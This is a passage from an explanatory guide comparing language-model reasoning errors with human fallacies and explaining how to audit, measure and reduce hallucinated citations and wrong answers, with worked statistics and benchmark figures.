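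Model errors also spread differently from human ones. The citation to a nonexistent Salton paper passed from one author to another over decades, and Dubin could trace it through their reference lists. One model serves many users at once, so the same wrong detail can appear in many texts whose writers have never read each other's work. Different models can also share an error, as some did about Martin Monperrus's doctorate. A reader who finds the same detail in three places may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

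Models do not always repeat the same invented answer. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Repetition is most likely when the training text makes one wrong answer much more probable than the others, as can happen with a famous name. Human errors are similar in this respect, since people also tend to credit prominent figures.

### An illusory inference

For inference, the similarities are closer. Consider this argument about a hand of cards:

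- Either there is a king and an ace in the hand, or there is a queen and a ten.
- There is a king in the hand.
- So there is an ace in the hand.

Many people find such arguments convincing, but they are invalid. Suppose the hand contains a king, a queen and a ten, and no ace. The first premise is true because there is a queen and a ten, and the second is true because there is a king, but the conclusion is false. The counterexample works even if "or" means "one or the other but not both", since the hand doesn't contain both a king and an ace.

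Psychologists call such a conclusion an illusory inference. According to the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"), people treat the first premise as a question about which of the two pairs is in the hand. They treat the king as an answer because it matches the first pair, and they drop the second pair too early. They can recover by asking a further question, such as "Could there be a queen and a ten as well?"

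In a similar problem, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. About 60% of people in one dataset agreed that Mary must have an ace.

#### Human fallacies as a share of model errors

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make the mistakes this theory predicts for people. They used a program to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, then gave the problems to 38 models.

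The problems used unfamiliar subjects so that models could not rely on knowledge of the world. In one, an alchemist has found that either cosmic dust transmutes and vital mercury bends time, or cosmic dust grants immortality and vital mercury affects spirits. The alchemist also knows that cosmic dust grants immortality. The tempting but invalid conclusion is that vital mercury affects spirits. The models were asked what, if anything, follows, and were told that possibly nothing does.

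Another model translated each answer into a formal language, and a program checked whether it followed from the premises. If it didn't, the researchers checked whether it was the conclusion that the theory predicts people will draw. They then calculated

fallacy rate = wrong answers that match the predicted human fallacy / all wrong answers

They measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. More capable models tended to have a higher fallacy rate. The rank correlation (ρ) was 0.360, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order. Squaring ρ shows that capability rank accounts for only about 13% of the variation in fallacy-rate rank.

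The result concerns the share of a model's errors that match the human fallacy, so it doesn't show that better models commit more fallacies overall. If two models each get 60 of 100 problems wrong, and 12 of one model's errors and 18 of the other's match the human fallacy, their fallacy rates are 20% and 30%, but they are equally accurate. Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between capability and the number of fallacies as a share of all answers, or between capability and correctness. On average, the models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%.

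In an earlier study, *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) counted fallacies directly and did find an increase. They gave 61 problems to three generations of OpenAI models, and human-like fallacies rose from 18% with GPT-3 to 33% with GPT-3.5 and 34% with GPT-4. Three related models from one company are much weaker evidence of a trend than 38 models from many companies.

#### The effect of premise order

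The order of the premises doesn't affect whether an argument is valid, but it does affect how people reason. The erotetic theory can explain this, because if "there is a king" comes first, there are no alternatives yet for it to eliminate.

Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises of problems on which models had committed the predicted fallacy. Depending on the model, between 20% and 88% of these problems were then answered correctly. The effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reversal removed half of the fallacies. Some fallacies might have disappeared on a second attempt even without the reversal.

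A checker can use this result by giving the model the same premises in a different order. If the conclusion changes, it needs a closer look.

The study used only problems that tend to mislead people, so the results don't show how often models commit these fallacies in ordinary text. The newest models dated from early 2025, and the researchers capped their reasoning at 2,400 tokens, which newer models often exceed. The researchers could not say why the fallacy rate rises in stronger models. These models may have learned from more examples of bad human reasoning, or post-training may have made them reason in more similar ways.

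### Believable conclusions

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias, and they often study it with syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises. Here are two examples:

- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The whale argument is valid although its conclusion is false. Many things that need water are not flowers, so the rose argument is invalid even though its conclusion is true.

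Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, found that both logic and belief had substantial effects on people's judgements. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015), a blog post, gives the shares of people who accepted each kind of argument:

| Conclusion | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 92% | 92% |
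| Unbelievable | 46% | 8% |

People were more likely to accept an argument when its conclusion was believable, by 46 percentage points for valid arguments and 84 points for invalid ones. They therefore did most of their logical checking when they did not believe the conclusion.

#### The same problems for people and models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and models the same new problems, which makes theirs one of the fairest comparisons. The models included GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2.

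On syllogisms, people and all the models were more accurate when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion. Both erred mainly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Individual problems that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even among problems of the same type.

The researchers also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, because either could reveal a D without a 3. Many people choose D and 3, but nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. They treat "if D then 3" as though it meant "if 3 then D", which is the confusion behind affirming the consequent.

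People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. They see that they must check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Realistic rules also helped all five models, three clearly and two marginally. The models generally did better than the human participants, who were not significantly above chance overall.

#### A newer test without people

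Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, repeated the syllogism test with 14 newer models but no human group. They used 160 syllogisms and measured belief bias as

bias = accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict

Twelve of the 14 models had a positive bias, and the average was 10.8 percentage points. The table shows five of the models. The last column is the share of valid arguments each model accepted.

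| Model | Agree | Conflict | Bias | Valid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.9 | 99.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 | 16.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | 93.1% |

The larger figures may have little to do with belief. Half of the syllogisms contained nonsense words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, most of the problems where logic and belief agree were invalid, and most of those where they conflict were valid. Based on the published totals, a program that answered "invalid" every time without reading the problems would get 64 of 82 right in the first group and 20 of 78 in the second, which would give it a bias of 52 points.

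Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like that program, since it rejected most valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B accepted nearly all of them, and its bias was negative. These figures are therefore poor evidence of how strongly belief affects weaker models. The four best models all had biases below 2 points, and their results are more reliable because neither problem can distort the figures much when a model gets nearly everything right in both groups.

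On these short problems, the best models of 2025 showed almost none of the human bias toward accepting bad arguments with believable conclusions. A checker who finds such an argument therefore has no particular reason to suspect that a leading model wrote it.

### Do models reason like people?

When language models and people make similar errors, the models may be reasoning like people, or only their outputs may be alike. Researchers can test these explanations by changing something in the problem that should not matter and checking whether the errors still match. They can also intervene inside the model.

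#### Evidence for a shared way of reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, made the most thorough comparison of human and model errors so far. They gave 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday events. In one, coffee is on a table, somebody turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The coffee gets colder because it isn't on the stove, and 79% of people answered correctly. When the problem said "stew" instead of "coffee", fewer than 1% did.

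A reasoner with a general understanding of stoves and tables should reason equally well in either case. Models and people made similar mistakes, and the accuracy of one model, Gemma 4 12B, closely followed that of people across problem types (a correlation of 0.89).

The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Some heads responded mainly to the things mentioned, such as a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation between them, such as "north of". Switching off the heads that respond to things made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off those that respond to relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching familiar patterns.

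The intervention shows why the models' answers resemble people's, but it can't show that human brains work the same way, because the researchers didn't switch off anything in a human brain. They also accept that people can represent abstract structure, and that someone who makes such a mistake can notice it on reflection.

#### Evidence that the resemblance is limited

The strongest models in the same study were more accurate than people but less like them. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the problems correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%, compared with 71% for people. This result and Richardson and colleagues' finding that more capable models make more human-like errors can both hold, because Richardson and colleagues measured only wrong answers, whereas Studdiford and Lupyan compared accuracy across all the problems. A model that makes few errors can differ from people overall even if the errors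 it does make are human-like.

A model can also show a human bias because it has read about that bias. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), researchers told models about experiments in which people had been either loss averse (more sensitive to losses than to gains) or gain seeking. Models that had read about loss-averse people became more loss averse. It made little difference whether the reported experiment had more than 10,000 participants or fewer than 50. People don't usually become loss averse by reading psychology papers, so the models' similar choices had a different cause.

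In other tests, even the outputs differ:

- *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that models mostly moved in the opposite direction to the usual human biases. The exception was anchoring, the pull of a number that somebody has mentioned first. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning.
- *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that models changed their stated beliefs more often than people did, but that people varied more in how far they moved.
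- *DERELAB* (2026) tested confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to a belief when the evidence goes against it. The bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, although extended reasoning suppressed it in one model.

These results best support a narrow claim, that many models share people's sensitivity to the content and order of a problem. Premise order and irrelevant words mislead models in the same way as people, which would be a coincidence if only the outputs looked alike. But models also overcorrect for human biases, or pick one up from a description of an experiment, more often than they would if they reasoned like people. Richardson and colleagues make no claim about shared internal processes, and that caution seems right.

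### Mistaken accounts of one's own reasons

People also give reasons that did not produce their answers. Evans and colleagues recorded what participants said about the syllogisms and interpreted some of it as rationalization, in which a person decides first and finds an argument afterwards. Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group of 70 people some of the same problems twice. Those who were wrong the first time were much more likely than others to be wrong again, and people even justified their wrong answers. A confident explanation is therefore weak evidence of how anyone reached a conclusion.

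An outsider can check whether a remark swayed a model more conclusively than whether it swayed a person. Researchers can show the remark to one group of people and withhold it from another, but this reveals its average effect, not whether it swayed a particular participant. With a model, the removal test can settle the individual case. However, a person has earlier drafts and conversations that may show when they first held the view.

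### Signs that help to tell the errors apart

An editor who finds an error may want to know whether a person or a model made it, because that affects what else to check. An invented reference from a model is a reason to look up the other references, while a person's misreading of a source is a reason to compare the other claims with their sources.

| Sign | Points towards | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
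| A real work matches the reference except for one detail | A person's slip | Models with web search also get single details wrong |
| No real work comes close, but the reference has a volume and page numbers | A model | People can invent a source on purpose |
| The same wrong reference occurs in papers that cite one another | Copying between people | The first paper may have taken it from a model |
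| The same wrong detail occurs in unrelated texts | A model with many users | The writers may have used the same faulty website |
| The writer has a copy of the source with notes from the time | A person's misreading | The writer may have used a model's summary as well |
| A model repeats the error when somebody asks it the same question | A model | The model may have learned the error from people |
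| The argument is an illusory inference or has a believable conclusion | Neither | People and models both make these errors |

None of these signs proves that a model made an error. Suppose a sign accompanies 60% of model errors and 10% of human errors, and models made 20 of the 100 errors in a set of manuscripts. The sign would then appear with 12 model errors and 8 human errors. An editor who blamed a model whenever the sign appeared would be wrong 40% of the time, even though a model error is six times as likely as a human one to carry the sign.

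People and models both contribute to many errors. In Ars Technica's story about Scott Shambaugh, a model paraphrased him and a journalist presented the paraphrase as a quotation. People first cited the nonexistent paper attributed to Salton, but a model trained on papers that cite it may now reproduce the citation for a user who has never heard of Salton.

An editor can learn more by asking the writer for the source and the passage that supports the claim. The writer may produce them, find the mistake while looking, or say where the reference came from. If the writer can't produce them, the editor has to remove the claim, whether a person or a model made the error.

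## Measuring the errors and reducing them

An editor with one manuscript can ask the writer for every source, but someone responsible for hundreds of AI-drafted texts, or choosing between two tools, can't check everything and needs to estimate how often each kind of error occurs.

### Auditing a body of text

1. Define the unit. For most purposes it is one claim or one attribution. Counted by sentence, sentence 3 of the sample passage is one error out of one. Counted by claim, it has three failures out of four. Both are right, but nobody can compare them.

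2. Number all the items of each type and let a random number generator choose which ones to check. People who choose by eye tend to pick claims that look doubtful, which inflates the rate, or claims that are easy to look up, which probably lowers it.

3. Check every chosen item with the procedure for its type. If an item is hard to check, don't swap it for an easier one. Record "not found" separately from "nonexistent".

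4. For each type of error, report the number of errors and the number of items checked.

The table shows an invented audit of 200 briefing notes.

| Error | Items checked | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited work does not exist | 60 references | 0 | 0% |
| Source does not support the claim | 60 attributed claims | 9 | 15% |
| Speaker never used the words | 20 quotations | 2 | 10% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 15 arguments | 3 | 20% |

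Across all item types, the audit found 14 errors in 155 items, or 9%. This overall rate is of little use because it depends on how many items of each type the auditor happened to check, and it doesn't show that these notes cite real works and then misreport them.

For a rate p from n items, the usual margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For the attributed claims, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 60), or 9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 24%. If a second tool had 5 errors in 60 claims, the auditor could not conclude that it was better. Halving the margin takes four times as many claims. The formula assumes that the items are independent, so 60 claims from 60 notes give the auditor more information than 60 claims from three notes.

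#### No errors in 60 claims

When the sample contains no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, so a different calculation is needed. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 60 claims is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This equals 0.05 when p is about 4.9%. A sample of 60 claims with no errors is therefore compatible with a true error rate of about 5%.

If a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of items gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate. An auditor therefore needs about 300 error-free items to show that the rate is below 1%, which makes sampling a poor way to look for rare errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate the excess of invented references on arXiv at 0.39%, and at that rate a sample of 60 references would contain none about 79% of the time. Checking every title against an index and following up the failures by hand is a better approach.

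#### A low error rate in a long text

Suppose a tool gets 2% of its claims wrong and writes a report with 50 claims. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance of at least one error.

This assumes that errors are independent, but the tests of cited medical answers suggest that they cluster. The average is one error per report either way, but if errors always came in groups of five, at most one report in five would contain any. Clustering makes an error-free report more likely, and makes finding one error a stronger reason to check the rest.

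#### A checker that is wrong about most of its flags

If an automatic checker flags 90% of false citations and 5% of true ones, then in a set of 1,000 citations of which 2% are false, it will flag 18 of the 20 false citations and 49 of the 980 true ones. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, will be correct.

The same checker's flags are right much more often when a larger share of the citations is false. If 20% of the citations are false, 82% of its flags are right. A vendor who advertises the higher figure may be reporting it accurately, but for texts with a much larger share of false citations than the buyer's.

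Even at 27% the checker is worth having as a sieve, since a person then reads 67 citations instead of 1,000 and finds all but two of the false ones. But nobody should report the share it flags, 6.7%, as the error rate. An auditor who knows the checker's catch rate c and false-alarm rate b can correct the share of flags f:

error rate = (f − b) / (c − b) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%

The correction is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 6% on this text, the corrected estimate would be 0.8%. The auditor should therefore measure both rates on a hand-checked sample of the same kind of text.

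### How to read published rates

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, tests models independently of the developers. It scores each answer as right, wrong, partly right or not attempted, and publishes three figures:

accuracy = right answers / all questions

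hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

A hallucination rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half of its answers are false.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 30. Its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it did not get right, or 25%. A later version also correctly answers 20 of the questions the first one declined. It still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate is now 10/20, or 50%.

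Wrong answers per 100 questions are easier to compare, and there are two ways to get them:

wrong answers per 100 = accuracy − net score = hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy)

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December 2026, while two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rates. The table converts these figures and adds the results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September for two earlier Claude models.

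| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | v1.1 | not given | 4% | at most 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | v1.1 | not given | 4% | at most 4 |
| LFM3-1.7B | v1.1 | not given | 8% | at most 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | older set | 67.2% | 72.6% | about 24 |
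| Claude Fable 5 | older set | 65.4% | 63.6% | about 22 |

A model can lead on accuracy and still do badly on the hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had measured until then, but because it attempted 93.4% of the questions, it also gave more wrong answers than Fable 5. The gain in accuracy and the loss from wrong answers cancelled out, so the two models tied on the net score.

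The tiny LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the list. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy is strongly related to size among open-weight models, so this one probably gives few correct answers and declines most of the questions. A low hallucination rate alone is therefore not enough reason to choose a model.

A reader who has an answer also wants to know what share of given answers are wrong. That share is about 13% (12 out of 91) for Fable 5.2, down from about 26% for Fable 5.1.

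When Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new set. Easier questions are therefore unlikely to explain the fall from about 24 to 12 wrong answers, although the two results are not strictly comparable. Leading models scored only slightly above 0 when the test came out in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), whereas Fable 5.2 now scores 67. Models do not seem to have simply memorised the published questions, since average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions.

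Some answers credited to a Claude Fable model come from a different model, because Anthropic's system can send a question to a fallback model when its safety filters flag the question. With Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's wider set of tests, mostly in scientific questions.

Developers' own figures can be much harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. By that evening, OpenAI had changed it to 2% and lowered the rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance, and it kept changing the hallucination rate afterwards.

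A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for the same model. Rates of 2% and 51% can both be correct because they measure different things. Anyone who quotes either should include the name of the test, the definition used and the date.

Artificial Analysis's result for Astra is also good news. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%, and Astra improved on that without losing accuracy, so it must have given at least about 45% fewer wrong answers. If its accuracy was 60%, for example, Astra gave about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions.

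### What each remedy removes and what it costs

A remedy that makes a model more cautious removes some right answers along with the wrong ones, so a fair test counts both. Some remedies also take extra time or money, or catch only one kind of error.

#### Permission to say "I don't know"

The cheapest remedy is a sentence in the request that allows the model to abstain. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tried this on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions, ten of each of these kinds:

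- The supplied text contains the answer.
- The text is missing or doesn't contain the answer.
- Two sources contradict each other.
- The text is on the right topic but lacks the answer.
- The question is unanswerable, and the request demands a confident answer anyway.

The models should have abstained on every kind of question except the first. Without an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o-mini answered 38% of the 50 questions when it should have abstained. With the instruction, that rate fell to zero. GPT-4o's rate fell from 30% to zero, and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 50% to 6%. However, the instruction also led GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o to each decline one of the ten answerable questions.

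That loss looks small only because four fifths of the questions were unanswerable. GPT-4o-mini originally answered 19 of the 40 questions it should have declined. If 90% of a user's questions were answerable, the same instruction would prevent about five bad answers per 100 questions and lose about nine good ones. The estimate of nine is very rough because it is based on one declined question out of ten answerable ones, but it shows why users should try the instruction on their own questions first.

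Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They added "I don't know" to the four options in medical entrance exam questions and told two small models to choose it unless certain. Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 27.3%, and its correct answers fell from 67.5% to 65.4%. The other model, Granite-3.3-2B, almost never answered "I don't know" on mathematics problems without set options.

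#### Supplying documents

Retrieval gives a model a better source than its memory. *HalluHard* (2026) measures how much this helps in 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. An automatic judge follows the citations in each answer and reads the full sources, including PDFs. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and just over 30% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search also had a rate of around 30%.

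Web search removed roughly half of the errors on deliberately hard questions, but the remaining error rate was still too high for published work. Newer models have since replaced both models tested, so the relative reduction is probably more informative than the error rates themselves.

*HalluHard* also found that the error rate depends significantly on how much a model reasons and on how far into the conversation a question comes. Early mistakes can carry over into later answers. A comparison of two models is therefore fair only if both use the same reasoning setting and are tested at the same turn.

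More reasoning should help most when the model can work out the answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did by spelling a word before counting its letters. Reasoning can't recover a birthday that the model never learned. Fable 5.2's results on AA-Omniscience fit this. Between its high and maximum settings, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, and wrong answers went from about 13 to about 12 per 100, a difference that could be due to rounding.

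Documents supplied to a model can contradict each other. When two sources did so in Hintsanen's tests, GPT-4o-mini chose one every time unless the request told it to abstain. A user who supplies several documents should ask the model to report any conflict between them.

#### Extracting exact passages before writing

A user can have the model first copy out the passages relevant to the question, word for word and with page numbers. The user, or a simple program, then searches the document for each passage and deletes any that don't appear there. The model then writes its answer from the remaining passages only.

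The case for this rests more on how the checks work than on any measured fall in errors. Reading a source to decide whether it supports a claim is slow, but searching it for exact words takes seconds. The search, which is the middle step, is essential because the passages a model supposedly copies may not be in the document, as Steven Rosenbaum found with his transcripts.

A genuine passage can still mislead out of context, so someone has to read around the ones that matter most.

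#### A fresh session or another model

Asking the same question twice costs little and removes many errors. The scores that Kalai and colleagues published for their simple fix, in which a model answers twice and abstains unless the answers agree, show how many. The difference between a model's score without a penalty and its score with a penalty of 1 is its share of wrong answers. Per 100 questions, that gives:

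| Model | Wrong answers, asked once | Wrong answers, asked twice | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 14 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 47 | 15 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 20 | 3 |

Three of the four models gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers, and every model lost fewer right answers than wrong ones. A user can do the same by hand, making the second attempt in a new conversation so that the first answer can't influence it.

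Agreement does not help when the same cause produces the same error twice. Hintsanen also tested a gate, a program that blocks answers without enough support. It combines three measures between 0 and 1: the agreement A among three answers to the same question, the overlap P with the answer to a reworded question, and the share C of the answer's words that occur in the supplied text. The gate blocks an answer if

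1 − (A + P + C) / 3 > 0.55

On questions with contradictory sources, wrong answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o still passed the gate 70% of the time. The models had chosen one source and used it consistently, so A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even those minimum values give a result of 0.54, just under the limit. But when Hintsanen supplied no text, the gate blocked 98% to 100% of answers, and the test could not show which of those answers were true.

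A second model can also make the same errors as the first, as happened with the biographies of Martin Monperrus. It is more useful when it is given a source to compare with the claim. It may still accept a citation that covers the right topic but doesn't support the claim, so a person should check the citations the argument depends on.

#### Asking the model to review itself

Challenging a model's answer in the same conversation is a weak check, because the model usually has no more information than it had when it first answered.

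Review works better when the model has new information to check its draft against, as Rao and Callison-Burch's models did with the stored record of each paper. A user can paste in the abstract, catalogue entry or table of contents and ask the model to list every difference from its draft.

A model has more information for reviewing its inferences than its attributions, because the text may already contain everything needed to check an inference. Asking the model to "describe a case where these premises are true and the conclusion is false" gives the user a case to inspect, whereas "check your logic" may produce only a verdict. The user still has to judge whether the case is possible.

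#### Training that rewards abstention

Developers, unlike users of a commercial model, can change its training to remove the incentive to guess. Jha and colleagues trained their two small models on about 8,000 exam questions. Each model gave several answers to a question, and training made the better-rewarded ones more probable. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −1, and "I don't know" scored r, which the researchers varied.

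Like a penalty in a test, these rewards set a confidence threshold. The model should answer only when its chance c of being right meets the condition

c > (1 + r) / 2

The threshold is 65% at r = 0.3 and 25% at r = −0.5. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining at r = −0.5 never improves the expected score. Neither model abstained at that setting. The table shows the results for Qwen-3-4B.

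| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, without the option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| None, with the option | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| r = −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| r = 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| r = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, but their figures for this model are less favourable. The first two settings did no better than offering the option alone, and they reduced the number of right answers. Only r = 0.3 clearly reduced errors. Compared with the untrained model that had the option, it removed 17 wrong answers and 17 right ones per 100 questions.

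Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the trained and untrained models both score about 38 points per 100 questions. If it loses three times as many, the untrained model scores −16.5 and the trained one 17.1. A hospital might well prefer the trained model, while someone brainstorming titles would not.

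A model may abstain on every question if the reward is too high for its ability. Granite-3.3-2B, which got fewer than half of the questions right, abstained on 78% of them at r = 0 and on all of them at r = 0.3.

On the mathematics problems, the reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain, because training can only reinforce a response that the model sometimes gives. The researchers had more success when they first trained it on exam questions in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the right answers. Its wrong answers to the mathematics problems then fell from 50.4% to 26.0%, and its right ones from 49.6% to 35.0%.

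The test sets had only about 100 questions, so a rate such as 10.3% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The fall from 27.3% to 10.3% is large enough to be real, but smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra's result on AA-Omniscience suggests that a leading developer can do better than a one-for-one exchange, though it doesn't show which change in the model was responsible.

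### An order of work when time is short

The order below puts first the errors that do the most harm if they get through.

1. Accusations and quotations. A false accusation can injure someone who has no part in the discussion, and a false quotation puts words in a real person's mouth. Check all of them, without sampling. If there is no time, cut them, because a text can usually manage without.

2. The references that the argument rests on. To find them, delete each one in turn and ask whether the conclusion would lose support. Confirm that these works exist, then apply the support test to the sentences that cite them.

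3. The inferences. Start with the step that leads to the main conclusion and look for a counterexample.

4. Everything else, including background details, dates and decorative references. Here a random sample is enough. If it contains an error, check the rest of that text.

In the sample passage, the quotation in sentence 2 comes first. Sentence 1 is second because the main premise of the argument about helmets comes from the theory. Sentence 5 is third, followed by the study in sentence 3 and Brankmoor's training in sentence 4. If the user plans to start monthly briefings because of that study, sentence 3 moves up to second. Sentence 6 matters only if the user wants to treat the answer as a second opinion, in which case they should do the removal test before relying on it.

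Someone who only wants to know whether to believe the conclusion could reasonably check inferences before references. The argument in sentence 5 fails even if every reference is correct, and a reader can discover that in a minute without looking anything up. Someone about to publish the text should keep to the order above, because a false quotation or accusation harms somebody else, while a bad argument mostly embarrasses its writer.
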